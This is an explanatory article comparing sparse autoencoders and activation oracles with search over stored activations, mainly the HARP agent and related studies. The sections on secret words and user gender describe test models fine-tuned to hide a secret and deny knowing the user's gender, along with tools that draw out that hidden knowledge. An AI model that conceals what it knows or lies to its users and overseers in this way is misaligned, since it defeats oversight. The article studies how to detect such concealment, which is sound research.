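# Do trained interpretability tools reveal more than a search of their own training data?

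## Reading a model's activations with trained tools and with search

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained neural network, rather than only its outputs. People design the training procedure but do not choose what the network learns, so researchers have to examine the network afterwards to find out. In a language model, the kind of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, they examine vectors, which are long lists of numbers that the model computes while turning input text into output text.

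Researchers have built several tools for putting those vectors into words. Sparse autoencoders and activation oracles are among the best known, and both must first be trained on a very large number of vectors. A method that needs less computation is to store vectors with the texts they came from, then find the stored vectors most similar to a new one and read their texts. Researchers disagree about whether the trained tools find anything that such a search would miss.

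### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector called an activation for each token. An activation has hundreds of numbers in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

Almost all current language models are transformers, and in a transformer the layers do not replace the vector as it goes by. They add to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms whatever has arrived at one token's position. If h(ℓ) is the activation after layer ℓ, then

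h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

By layer 20, a token's activation is its starting vector plus everything that twenty layers have added. Attention moves information between tokens, so the activation at a full stop can contain a lot of information about the sentence before it, such as its topic or tone, which makes even a single activation worth reading.

There is no reason to expect any single number in the residual stream to represent a concept, such as the colour blue. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, and every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would change the individual numbers but leave the model's behaviour the same. Inside the MLPs, the individual numbers (neurons) do have a distinct role, but they often respond to several unrelated concepts. A popular explanation is that models represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so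 concepts have to share them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats this as a hypothesis and notes that such neurons also appear in networks with more than enough dimensions for their concepts.

So most tools look instead for directions, which are fixed vectors that each stand for a concept. Researchers hope that an activation is roughly a weighted sum of these vectors, with a large weight on "legal language" if the text is a contract. Barez and colleagues consider this a useful approximation that holds in some settings, since researchers have also found concepts that no single direction captures.

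### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The general idea goes back to 1990s research on how the brain might represent images. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues were among those who brought it to language models, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023).

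The SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list of coefficients f, nearly all of them zero. The decoder multiplies each direction in the dictionary by its coefficient and adds up the results, which gives a rebuilt activation x̂:

f = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

Training sets the matrices E and D and the offsets b and c. The function σ turns negative values (in some versions, small positive ones too) into zero. The columns of D are the dictionary's directions, and each of them is a feature. Training looks for the values that make this loss as small as possible, on average, over a huge number of activations:

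loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the coefficients' sizes, weighted by λ. Without this penalty the dictionary would be of little help, because a dictionary with many more directions than dimensions can build any given vector in infinitely many ways, and most of them need not mean anything. The penalty favours the ways that use few directions.

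Ideally, training would penalise the number of non-zero coefficients, but that count changes in jumps, so it has no slope for ordinary training to follow. Early SAEs penalised the sum of the coefficients' sizes instead. Training could lower that penalty without making anything sparser, by shrinking every coefficient and lengthening every direction to compensate, so researchers fix each direction's length at one. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) uses a method from earlier work on SAEs that penalises the count itself, with approximate slopes. This Google DeepMind release contains more than 400 SAEs for the company's openly available Gemma 2 models. Their dictionaries range from about 16,000 to a million features, and each SAE was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens of text.

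The training loss doesn't involve words, so training produces a numbered set of directions that are labeled afterward. In Cunningham and colleagues' procedure, a language model is given passages on which a feature is active and writes a short description. It then predicts, from the description alone, how active the feature will be on other passages. The label's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. The first five features in one of their dictionaries give a fair idea of the results. A description about the letter W and words that begin with it scored 0.55, "Legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and a description about actions performed by a subject or object scored −0.11, which means its predictions were slightly negatively correlated with the feature's activity. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues,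 2026), a review of 138 studies, therefore treats a feature's label as a hypothesis to be checked on fresh examples that include near misses.

Reading activations with an SAE already involves a kind of search. Somebody, usually a language model, looks at stored texts and writes the words that appear in the reading. Training supplies the directions used to select those texts.

### Activation oracles

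An activation oracle is a language model fine-tuned (trained further) to take activations as input and answer questions about them in words. It doesn't use a fixed dictionary. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) developed the method from LatentQA, which was earlier and narrower work.

To use one, a researcher runs the target model, the model under study, on some text and saves the activations for one or more tokens. The researcher then writes a prompt for the oracle. It gives the number of the layer that the activations came from, followed by one placeholder token (a plain question mark) for each activation, followed by a question, for instance whether the sentiment is positive. As the oracle processes this prompt, the software adds each saved activation v to the oracle's own residual-stream vector h at the matching placeholder, just after the second layer:

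h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The fraction has the same direction as v but unit length, and multiplying it by ‖h‖ gives it the length of h, the vector already in place. This rescaling matters because activations from different layers can differ in length by orders of magnitude.

An unmodified language model can sometimes interpret an activation inserted like this, but it hasn't been trained to do so. Fine-tuning uses activations whose source text is known, so the correct answers are known too, such as whether the film review was favourable. Training adjusts the oracle's weights until its answers agree with the correct ones. The oracle can then answer new questions about new activations. "Verbalizer" is the general word for any language model that puts activations into words, with or without this training.

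The AI company Anthropic, which took part in the work, has published a comparison of oracles with older tools. An SAE can in principle reveal things that nobody thought to ask about, whereas an oracle answers questions but can use the full range of natural language to do so. This freedom could let an oracle add its own inferences. Suppose the target model represents several facts about a user but has never combined them into the conclusion that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to guess demographics might combine them itself and answer "Irish", leading a researcher to believe wrongly that the target model had reached that conclusion. A linear probe or an SAE is less able to do this because it is much simpler.

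### Searching stored activations

Retrieval compares a new activation with stored ones and needs no dictionary or fine-tuning. A researcher first runs the target model over a body of text and stores each activation with the words around its token. A program then ranks the stored activations by their similarity to the new one and returns the text stored with the nearest.

The inner product, a common measure of similarity, is found by multiplying two vectors number by number and adding up the results. Another measure, the cosine, divides the inner product by the lengths of both vectors, so it depends only on the angle between them. Suppose activations had three numbers instead of thousands, and a new one, q = (3, 2, 0), came from a passage about a lawsuit over a song. Here are four records from the store.

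| Stored text | Activation | Inner product with q | Cosine with q | Inner product after removing "music" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the band's second album | (6, 0, 2) | 18 | 0.79 | 0 |
| royalties owed to the singer | (2, 2, 0) | 10 | 0.98 | 4 |
| the judge dismissed the appeal | (0, 4, 0) | 8 | 0.55 | 8 |
| fold in the egg whites | (0, −2, 2) | −4 | −0.39 | −4 |

The inner product ranks the album first, largely because its vector is long. The cosine ranks the royalties first because their vector points in nearly the same direction as q. Real activations also share a large common component that has little to do with content and makes them all look alike. In *Retrieval is Enough*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) correct for this by subtracting the store's average activation from every vector before comparing any.

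The table's last column depends on some simple linear tools that usually accompany a search. One of these, the difference of means, finds a direction for a concept by subtracting the average of some activations that do not express it from the average of some that do, then scaling the result to length one. The two musical records average (4, 1, 1) and the other two average (0, 1, 1). The difference is (4, 0, 0), so the "music" direction is u = (1, 0, 0).

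Such a direction is called a linear probe when it is used for scoring. The inner product of q and u is 3, which measures how strongly the new activation expresses music. Researchers also find probe directions by fitting a simple classifier to labelled activations. This involves some training, but very little, and Balasubramanian and Feizi count probes among the training-free methods. A good score shows only that the information is present, and Barez and colleagues stress that the target model may not use it.

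Projecting a direction out means subtracting from an activation whatever part of it lies along that direction:

q′ = q − (q · u)u = (3, 2, 0) − 3 × (1, 0, 0) = (0, 2, 0)

Once music is removed, a second search ranks the judge first by both measures. Repeating these steps of searching, naming the dominant theme and removing it can extract several concepts from a single activation without training anything.

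### The question and a working test

A search needs only the activations used to train an SAE and the texts later used to label its features. It can also use an oracle's training set, which adds questions and correct answers. So when either tool gives a good reading of a new activation, it is fair to ask whether training revealed anything that a search of the same data would have missed.

Balasubramanian and Feizi, of the University of Maryland, put the question in this form in July 2026 in *Retrieval is Enough*, which the International Conference on Machine Learning lists for that year. Belinda Li and colleagues had already made the comparison in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), where they fine-tuned models to describe their own features and used a nearest-neighbour search as a baseline. With 0.8% of the data, the fine-tuned models did about as well as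 the search.

As a working definition, a trained tool adds something if it beats the best search procedure given the same records, which are the activations, the texts that produced them, and any labels or answers used in training. A search given fewer records would be at a disadvantage unrelated to training. If any search matches the tool on a task, the tool adds nothing there by this definition, but a tool that beats one search may still be matched by a better one.

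The test also doesn't account for storage. Lieberum and colleagues report that 8 billion activations from one place in one layer of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 take up about 100 tebibytes of disk. An SAE with 131,000 features, trained on that many activations, works out to less than 4 gigabytes at the same precision. A tool that did no better than search could easily be worth having for its size, even though it would reveal no more about the target model.

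Existing work suggests three answers. Balasubramanian and Feizi conclude from experiments with HARP, a language-model agent that searches stored activations, that current trained tools do not yet go beyond their training data. Before that comparison existed, Karvonen and colleagues concluded that practice on varied questions gives an oracle a general ability to put activations into words. If they are right, training supplies something that no store of old answers contains. Millicent Li and colleagues, in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), found that a method with no access to the target model's internals can do well on a commonly used task. This suggests a third answer, that such tests mostly measure information in the input text, so a win for either training or search reveals little about the target model.

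## The case that trained tools are compressed databases

Balasubramanian and Feizi describe SAEs and activation oracles as a "lossy database", a fixed collection of activations that training has compressed into a dictionary or a fine-tuned model. Lossy compression, which JPEG uses, makes a file smaller by permanently discarding some detail.

If a trained tool is a compressed copy of its data, it should be compared with a search of the full data. Such a search could return details that a dictionary of fixed size has no room for, and adding documents would fill gaps without retraining. Training an SAE or an oracle takes orders of magnitude more compute than simple linear methods, and people usually justify this by expecting the trained tool to find richer structure. That justification is much weaker if a search does as well.

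Balasubramanian and Feizi built a search agent, HARP (Hypothesis-driven Agentic Retrieval and Probing), to test this. They compared it with public SAEs and a public oracle, using activations from the target model, Google's Gemma 2 9B.

### The store

HARP's store comes from about 3,900 documents in the Pile, a public collection of text for training language models. Roughly 48% of them are web pages, 14% are question-and-answer threads from Stack Exchange and 11% are scientific papers. The rest includes computer code, court opinions, patents and old books. A program cuts each document into pieces of 1,024 tokens and runs the target model on them. At every token, it saves the activation with the 64 characters on either side and marks the token so the agent can see which word the activation belongs to.

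This gives about 26 million pairs of activation and text for each layer. At two bytes per number, the vectors for one layer of Gemma 2 9B take a little under 200 gigabytes, so they fit on one machine's disk. Each Gemma Scope SAE was trained on at least 150 times as many activations. The search's win with so few records is impressive, although those records also differ from the SAE's training data.

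Before comparing anything, HARP subtracts the store's average activation, which it estimates from a sample of 2 million. It then goes a step further and removes the ten top principal components from each query. These are the ten directions along which the stored activations vary most. Such directions can dominate a similarity score without having much to do with what a passage is about. If the rows of U are those ten directions, all of length one and at right angles to each other, the score of a stored activation x for a query q is

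score = (Pq) · x, where P = I − UᵀU

HARP applies P only to the query, not to the 26 million stored vectors. Applying it to both would give the same dot products, since (Pq) · x equals (Pq) · (Px). A direction removed from the query contributes nothing, however much of it a stored activation has. The agent can also filter out records whose marked token is a punctuation mark, a digit, or a very common word such as "the" or "she", because these tend to fill the top of the list.

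### Query, hypothesis, removal

The agent is GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. For each kind of task, it gets a page of instructions and a subset of the tools. When the task is to discover what concepts an activation contains, it has up to 25 rounds. It never receives the text that the activation came from, and all of its evidence comes from the store.

For the earlier passage about a lawsuit over a song, the agent queries the store with the passage's activation and gets back about ten records. Most of them mention bands, albums or singers, so its hypothesis is "music". To turn this into a direction, it picks retrieved records that fit the hypothesis and some that do not, and takes the difference between the two groups' means. If it can't find good contrasting records, it can use a vector of zeros instead, because HARP has already subtracted the average activation.

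Next the agent projects the music direction out of the passage's activation and queries the store with what is left. If the new results are about judges and appeals, it accepts "music" and moves on to the legal concept. If they are still about albums, the direction has failed to capture the concept. The agent can then choose better examples or conclude that music takes up more than one direction. If it concludes the latter, it gathers 15 to 25 stored records about music, finds the three to five directions that account for most of the variation among them, and removes those directions all at once.

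This check helps rule out made-up themes. An agent could easily invent a theme for any list of neighbours, but HARP's agent has to make the theme go away by removing a specific direction, which would usually fail if the theme were invented. As with a linear probe, though, success does not show that the target model uses the concept.

Concept directions are rarely at right angles, so removing them one after another in the projection step goes wrong. Let the activation be q = (3, 2, 0) and the music direction (1, 0, 0), as before, and suppose the law direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0), which includes some music because many of the retrieved legal texts were about royalties. Removing music leaves (0, 2, 0). Removing law from that leaves (−0.96, 0.72, 0), which has a negative amount of music in it, so the next query would favour texts as unlike music as possible.

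HARP avoids this by always going back to the original activation and removing all the accepted directions together. It finds the weighted sum of directions that comes closest to q and subtracts it from q. Here that sum is 1.5 × music + 2.5 × law, which equals q exactly, so nothing remains. At the end, HARP uses the same kind of fit to rank the concepts by the size of their weights. Law would rank first here, even though the agent found music first.

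### Discovering what a document is about

The first experiment used this full loop on two sets of 200 documents, BILLS (bills from the US Congress) and WIKI (Wikipedia articles). HARP, the SAE and the oracle each produced a list of concepts from a document's activations.

The oracle can simply answer a question about which concepts are present, but with an SAE somebody has to choose which of the active features to report. Balasubramanian and Feizi adapted a procedure that Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, had designed for finding out what a model is hiding. It gives each active feature a score that depends on its coefficient c and on f, the share of all tokens on which the feature is active:

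score = c · log(1/f)

The logarithm gives more weight to rare features. With natural logarithms, a feature with a coefficient of 10 that is active on half of all tokens scores 6.9, while one with a coefficient of 3 that is active on one token in 10,000 scores 27.6. GPT-5 nano, another small OpenAI model, then turns the labels of the top features into a list of concepts.

A language model graded the lists. One grade, from 0 to 5, was for coverage, or how well the list as a whole identified what the document was about. Under the grading instructions, a list of five concepts like "legal language" and "government documents" should get only 1 for a bill, because it would fit almost any bill. Specific concepts earn high grades, such as "Trans Fat Labeling" for a bill about trans-fat labels. A separate check marked near-duplicates such as "Fisheries" and "Fishing", so that a tool could not raise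 its score for important concepts by listing the same one more than once.

HARP had 1.9 times the coverage of the trained tools on BILLS and 1.6 times on WIKI. For BILLS, however, Balasubramanian and Feizi had added legal documents to the store, so the margin there reflects extra data as well as a different method. They present the ability to add documents as one of the method's strengths. If a store has little on a subject, its owner can run the target model over new texts and then search them, whereas an SAE or an oracle would need more training. This practical advantage is hard to dispute, and it fits the database picture well.

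### Detecting and steering

The remaining experiments gave the scores below. Higher is better throughout, and the scales differ from row to row.

| Task | Measure | HARP | Activation oracle | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept detection, all negatives | AUC | 0.892 | 0.877 | 0.704 |
| Concept detection, hard negatives | AUC | 0.856 | 0.756 | 0.693 |
| Steering, combined grade | 0 to 2 | 0.20 | not tested | 0.02 |
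| Steering, concept relevance | 0 to 2 | 0.78 | not tested | 0.42 |
| Secret words | share of guesses correct or closely related | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| User gender | share of guesses correct | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.72 |

Concept detection means distinguishing texts that involve a concept from texts that do not. The ten concepts came from AxBench, a benchmark where simple methods had already outperformed SAEs. Some negative examples were random texts, and others, the hard negatives, were about something close to the concept. Recognizing the general subject would not be enough to rule out the hard negatives. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

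For each concept, HARP's agent wrote 25 pairs of short sentences that differed only in whether they expressed the concept. It fetched their activations from the target model and took the difference between the two groups' means as the concept's direction d. A text's score was the largest value of a · d across its tokens' activations a. This method doesn't query the store, so the result supports linear probes more directly than it supports retrieval.

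The setup looks generous to the SAE, because AxBench takes its concepts from the labels of SAE features, so the experimenters knew exactly which feature to use. They scored each text by that feature's highest activation, and the SAE still did much worse than HARP. The oracle received the average of the text's activations and answered whether the text involved the concept. Its score was the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No".

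HARP leads the oracle by 0.015 on all negatives. Balasubramanian and Feizi give no error bars because, they say, these would be much smaller than the effects. That is plausible for the SAE's deficit but less so for a gap this small on ten concepts. The hard negatives are more informative, because the oracle's score falls by 0.121 on them and HARP's by only 0.036. Balasubramanian and Feizi take this as a sign that the oracle relies partly on surface cues. They add that the oracle was trained on classification questions of this sort, which makes its result more disappointing. Using a single averaged vector may also have blurred the distinctions that the hard negatives depend on.

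A concept's direction d can be used to steer the target model as well as to measure how far an activation points along it. To steer, the experimenter adds a multiple of d to the activations at layer 31 while the model is writing, and checks whether the text moves towards the concept. GPT-5 mini graded each text from 0 to 2 for relevance to the concept, relevance to the user's instruction, and fluency. The combined grade is the harmonic mean of the three, so a fluent and helpful answer that ignores the concept gets 0, as does incoherent text about the concept.

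Each method was tried at seven strengths, and the best one was kept for each concept. The oracle produces no directions, so it could not be included. HARP clearly beat the SAE, but neither did well. HARP's combined grade of 0.20 was ten times the SAE's but only a tenth of the maximum. At a strength of 50, HARP's directions left instruction-following almost intact, at 1.84 out of 2, but at 200 and above both fluency and instruction-following collapsed. With the SAE, only one of the ten concepts ("JSON references") got a combined grade above zero at any strength.

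### Secret words and the user's gender

The last two experiments come closest to how safety researchers want to use these tools, which is to find out what a model has learned but does not say. Both used a kind of test model designed by Cywiński and colleagues, who fine-tuned copies of Gemma 2 9B on 300 conversations in which the assistant gives hints about a secret word and the user tries to guess it. The word never appears in these conversations, so the model has to work it out from the hints. Further examples train the model not to reveal it. Such a small and narrow training set can leave unnaturally strong traces in a model's activations, which would make any tool that reads activations look better than it is. To prevent this, Cywiński and colleagues mixed in at least ten times as much unrelated chat.

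Balasubramanian and Feizi used 20 of these models, with secrets such as "moon", "salt" and "clock", and gave each ten prompts like "Could I have a hint, please?" The tools got an activation from the marker that opens the assistant's turn, before the model began its hint, and did not see the reply.

HARP uses a very simple form of retrieval for this task. The agent makes one query, with common tokens filtered out, reads the ten records returned and names their shared theme. It does not run a second round or use a concept direction or projection. A guess counted as correct if it was the secret word or closely related to it, so "music" would count for "song" and "stone" for "rock", but "water" would not count for "ship". The authors defend this rule on the grounds that the models learned their secrets through hints about meaning. The scores therefore don't measure how often the agent found the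 exact word.

The oracle scored highest, at 80%. HARP scored 73% and did at least as well as the oracle on several words, including "blue", "book", "moon" and "rock". The SAE scored 51%. It was reliable on a few words, such as "flame" and "snow", but poor on most others.

In the gender experiment, the target models had learned to assume that the user was a man or a woman and to tailor their advice to that assumption, while denying that they knew the user's gender. HARP went back to contrasting pairs, such as two sentences about a doctor that differ only in "she" and "he". The difference between the mean activations of the two sets gave a gender direction. HARP then took the target models' activations at the user's first-person pronouns ("I", "my"), subtracted the original Gemma model's activations at the same positions, and checked whether the result pointed towards the female or the male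 end of that direction.

HARP was right 94% of the time and the oracle 91%. The SAE was right 72% of the time when restricted to features whose labels explicitly concerned gender, and did no better than chance without that restriction. The oracle did better than HARP when the prompt asked directly about the user, while HARP did better on ordinary questions whose best answer depends on gender. HARP's overall lead of three percentage points amounts to about a dozen prompts out of roughly 400, and the test covered only two fine-tuned models.

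The paper's abstract says that HARP outperforms both trained tools on four tasks, including secret elicitation. This is wrong for the secret words, where the oracle was ahead by seven points. The claim may refer to the two experiments combined, but a simple average of the two scores still favours the oracle, by 0.855 to 0.835. The discussion section calls HARP "competitive" on all four tasks, which is fair. That is enough to support the database argument, since search only has to come close to the trained tools.

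### What the single query shows

Balasubramanian and Feizi call the secret-word result direct evidence that the oracle's advantage is "largely due to retrieval", even though HARP scored lower than the oracle. HARP got most of the way to the oracle's score with a single lookup and no training for the task.

This argument has some merit. The store contains only activations from a few thousand ordinary documents, none of them about secret words or guessing games. If the nearest activations come from documents about the moon when the secret is "moon", then the secret is fairly easy to read from the activation, and a tool can report it without deep insight. The oracle's 80% therefore doesn't prove such insight.

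But similar scores do not show that two methods work in the same way. To show that the oracle is in effect doing retrieval, we would want evidence that the two methods fail on the same prompts, or that the oracle's answers get worse when its training data lacks texts about the secret. Some of retrieval's score also comes from the agent, GPT-4o mini, which has to infer the theme of ten text snippets and uses a good deal of general knowledge to do so.

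In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) studied a different target model, Qwen3-8B. They found that oracles trained on the activations of a model with a secret word often became worse at reporting that word, although it could still be decoded from the oracles' own activations. This result fits the database picture badly, because more records about a concept should make a database better at finding it.

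### Limits, costs and the call for harder tests

The paper presents its results as a lower bound on what retrieval can do, not as an upper bound on what trained tools can do. HARP had a small store, a cheap agent and simple tools, and improving any of these might raise its scores. The experiments also don't rule out a trained tool that would far outperform HARP. The paper's conclusion is qualified with "not yet" because it covers only current methods.

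All of HARP's tools are linear, and the authors accept that this puts some concepts out of its reach. Suppose that one number in an activation is 1 if Ann agrees to a plan and 0 if she does not, and that another number does the same for Bob. No direction can pick out the cases where exactly one of them agrees. A score along any direction has the form s = a × Ann + b × Bob, and so

s(only Ann) + s(only Bob) = s(both) + s(neither)

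The two cases on the left therefore cannot both score higher than the two on the right. HARP could find such a concept only if the target model already computed it and represented it as a separate direction. The paper also lists computations that take several steps across layers, which a search of one layer's activations would miss. A trained tool might be expected to outperform a search on such concepts and computations, but none of the four tasks was designed to test them.

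HARP also takes more compute per query than a trained tool. An SAE or an oracle gives a reading in a single pass, while HARP may need dozens of calls to a language model. Balasubramanian and Feizi note that this is still far less compute than training takes, and that caching or a smaller agent would reduce it. But HARP has to make these calls for every query, whereas a tool is trained only once. For a researcher with a few puzzling activations, HARP is the obvious choice. A company that wanted to read every activation of a model in daily use would probably need less compute in the long run with a trained tool.

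The paper ends by calling for better benchmarks, on which a tool can do well only by getting more out of its training data than a search can. If a single lookup nearly matches the best trained tool on a test, that test gives little reason to build a better trained tool. This seems right whether or not one accepts the database argument, and it applies to HARP's own four tasks as much as to other benchmarks.

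No direct reply to the paper or replication of it seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The closest thing to a new test, however, favored a trained model over search. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write text that reproduces a given activation. Its texts came closer to the target (a cosine of 0.80 to 0.87) than the best match from a plain search of about 10 million activations from its own training text (0.60).

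## The case that training adds something search lacks

A search of the training data can return only what is already there. If training on many activations teaches a tool to describe activations in general, it could also describe ones unlike any in its training data. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that activation oracles have this general ability. Their main evidence is that oracles trained only on the original target model can still extract facts that later fine-tuning added to copies of it.

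Other researchers have addressed the question more directly, some by comparing a trained explainer with a search of its own training set, and others by making the trained part too small to hold that set.

### How an oracle practises

An oracle's training set has about a million examples from three tasks, and every activation in it comes from the unmodified target model.

The largest task, with 600,000 examples, is context prediction. The oracle gets activations from a short run of tokens and must predict the tokens just before or after it. These tokens never overlap with the ones that supplied the activations, so the oracle has to use whatever the activations contain about their surroundings. Half of the text comes from web pages and half from conversations with chatbots. No one has to label the examples, so researchers can make as many as they have text for.

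Another 336,000 examples are yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review is negative or whether a statement is true, adapted from seven existing datasets. Two thirds of them give the oracle a single activation from near the end of the text. An oracle given activations for the whole text could often answer by text inversion, reconstructing the words and using them to find the answer.

The remaining 64,000 examples come from LatentQA. In these, the target model has standing instructions, such as to talk like a pirate. The oracle answers questions about those instructions using the target model's activations on either the instructions themselves or the conversation that follows.

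The oracle receives its activations through the rescaled addition described earlier. LatentQA overwrote the placeholder's vector instead. When Karvonen and colleagues tried this after the second layer, activation lengths grew 100,000-fold during training. Adding a vector of matched length fixed the problem.

Training an oracle for Gemma 2 9B took about 12 hours on one high-end graphics processor. The training program computes activations as needed and then discards them, because storing them all, as a search must, would take too much disk space.

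### Reading what fine-tuning put there

The main tests used fine-tuned copies of the original model, but the oracle was trained only on the original. Its training data therefore didn't include what the copies learned during fine-tuning.

Three of the tests came from Cywiński and colleagues. In their secret-word test, Taboo, the target model refused a demand for the word. The oracle received the activations for the whole prompt and a single question, "What is the secret word in this text?" It was right 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier interpretability method, which was based on the logit lens (a way of converting an activation directly into a word from the model's vocabulary). The oracle's 80% in HARP's version of the test came from gentler prompts, a scoring rule that accepted related words, and a single activation at the start of the assistant's turn. Karvonen and colleagues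 had already found that using this activation worked noticeably better than using the whole prompt.

The oracle identified the user's gender correctly 97% of the time. In the third test, the target model followed encoded instructions, and the oracle recovered 59% of them, compared with 52% for the best interpretability method. Simple prompting did even better on this test. The researchers had the model continue a user message that began with words like "The secret is", and it often revealed the instruction.

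These scores show that an oracle can name something that appears neither in the prompt nor in any training example about that model. They do not rule out that a search would also succeed, and HARP scored 73% on the secret words using a store of ordinary documents, which suggests that it would.

PersonaQA should be harder for a search. Millicent Li and colleagues designed this test, but their data is not public, so Karvonen and colleagues built their own version. They invented 100 people, each with a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music. They shuffled these attributes so that a name would give no clue to them. For example, "Ahmed Hassan" might come from Italy and like jollof rice. They fine-tuned target models on 500 short biographies and interviews per person, ran the models on a prompt such as "My name is Ahmed Hassan", and asked the oracle about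 the person's favourite food.

The control was Patchscopes, a general method for inserting an activation into an unmodified language model while it processes a different prompt, which here amounts to an untrained oracle. On the open models, it answered about 5% of the questions correctly, compared with about 14% for the fully trained oracles. On Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, oracles reached 35%, although one trained only on the LatentQA examples did about as well as one trained on all the data.

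Fourteen percent is low, but the best possible score is unclear. The fine-tuned models could answer more than 80% of open questions about these people, but when the researchers turned the same facts into yes-or-no questions, accuracy fell to about 55%, barely better than guessing. The facts may therefore not have a very stable form in the activations. On a related version of the data, linear probes reached only 25%. Some of the gain over Patchscopes may also come from learning to answer in the expected form, which an untrained model often fails to do, rather than from reading activations.

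A search would do well on PersonaQA only if the activation for Ahmed Hassan's name lay near activations from texts about jollof rice. It seems more likely to lie near those from texts in which people introduce themselves or other Arabic names occur. This is a guess, because Karvonen and colleagues did not try a search. If it is right, PersonaQA is a better place than the secret words to look for an advantage of training.

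In the fourth test, the trained tool tied with an untrained method, the Activation Difference Lens. This method runs the same text through the original model and its fine-tuned copy, subtracts one's activations from the other's, and interprets the differences with Patchscopes and steering. The target models had been fine-tuned to give risky financial advice, give bad medical advice or encourage dangerous sports. An agent based on GPT-5 read each tool's output, questioned the models and guessed the purpose of the fine-tuning. It averaged 2 out of 5 with either tool, slightly more than it did without access to the models' internals.

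This tie is very weak evidence that the two tools are equally good. A guess earned 2 points for identifying the topic, and more only for detecting that something was wrong with the model. But the researchers had mixed in so much ordinary chat that five of the six models behaved almost normally outside their topic, so even a much better tool could hardly have scored much above 2. The oracle was more practical because it needed no adjustment for the task, whereas the Activation Difference Lens needs about 100 trial runs to find a good steering strength. The oracle also handled difference vectors, which its training had not included.

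### More examples and more kinds of them

If training gives an oracle a general ability, more varied practice should strengthen it. Karvonen and colleagues compared the untrained model with three oracles across twelve combinations of model and test: one trained on the LatentQA examples alone, one also trained on the yes-or-no questions, and one trained on the full mixture. The full-mixture oracle did best in ten combinations and was within the margin of error of the best in the other two.

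Every added task made the training set larger as well as more varied. To separate the two effects, the researchers trained two oracles for Qwen3-8B on 400,000 examples each. One was trained only on questions with answers, while 60% of the other's examples were context prediction. The second oracle saw far fewer questions in training but answered questions better on most of the tests. Increasing the mixed training set from 400,000 examples to the full million improved results further.

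These results support the idea of a general ability, but the database view can also explain them. A context-prediction example pairs an activation with nearby text, as does a record in HARP's store. Adding 600,000 such examples gives the oracle much broader coverage than film reviews and questions about verb tense could. A search would also improve if its owner replaced many narrow records with broad ones. To tell the explanations apart, someone would have to give a search the same sets of records and compare how fast it and the oracle improve.

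### A trained explainer against its own training set

The most direct test of this kind came before HARP. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Belinda Li and colleagues used SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B with about 131,000 features per layer, most of them labeled on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features. They held out 50 features per layer for testing and fine-tuned a copy of Llama to write a feature's label when given its direction.

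The baseline was a search of the same features and labels the tool was trained on. For each new vector, it found the training feature whose inner product with the vector was largest and returned that feature's label. One version searched the features of every layer, and another searched only the layer the vector came from.

The test used three kinds of vectors: the held-out features, raw activations from web text, and differences between the activations for two sentences that differ in one fact, such as "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of". The explainer had trained only on features.

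No correct label exists for a raw activation, so the researchers used the kind of score that Cunningham and colleagues gave to feature labels, the correlation between predicted and actual activity, here multiplied by 100. Let v be the vector and h(t) the target model's activation at token t. The vector's activity at that token is

a(t) = h(t) · v

A separate language model, the simulator, makes the predictions from the description. If the description is "city names" and the text is "She flew from Tokyo to Paris", the simulator should predict high values on the two city names and low values elsewhere. A perfect description would score 100 and a useless one about 0.

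| Method | Held-out features | Raw activations | Activation differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Search, all layers | 33.7 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
| Search, same layer | 29.4 | 40.7 | 28.6 |
| SelfIE (untrained), best of five | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-8B | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |

The fine-tuned Llama outscores the better of the two searches by 11.4 points on features, 9.0 on raw activations and 3.4 on differences, with all standard errors below one point. The lead on raw activations is the most impressive, because the explainer had not been trained on them. The researchers repeated the feature test on Gemma 2 9B, HARP's target model, this time grading by similarity to the existing labels. The best trained explainer scored 57, and the better search scored 33.

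Training also needed much less data than search. On Llama's features, the explainer scored 76.2 and the search 58.5 under the same kind of grading when both had the whole training set. With only 1,024 features per layer, or 0.8% of the data, the explainer reached about 92% of the search's final score. Labels take a lot of resources to produce, so needing fewer would matter in practice even if search eventually caught up.

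### What the untrained model can already do

SelfIE, which needs no training, puts the vector into an unmodified copy of the model in place of a word and prompts the model for the word's meaning. It beat both searches on held-out features and raw activations, and lost only on differences. Some of the explainer's lead over search must therefore come from the language model it started from, which can already partly interpret its own activations.

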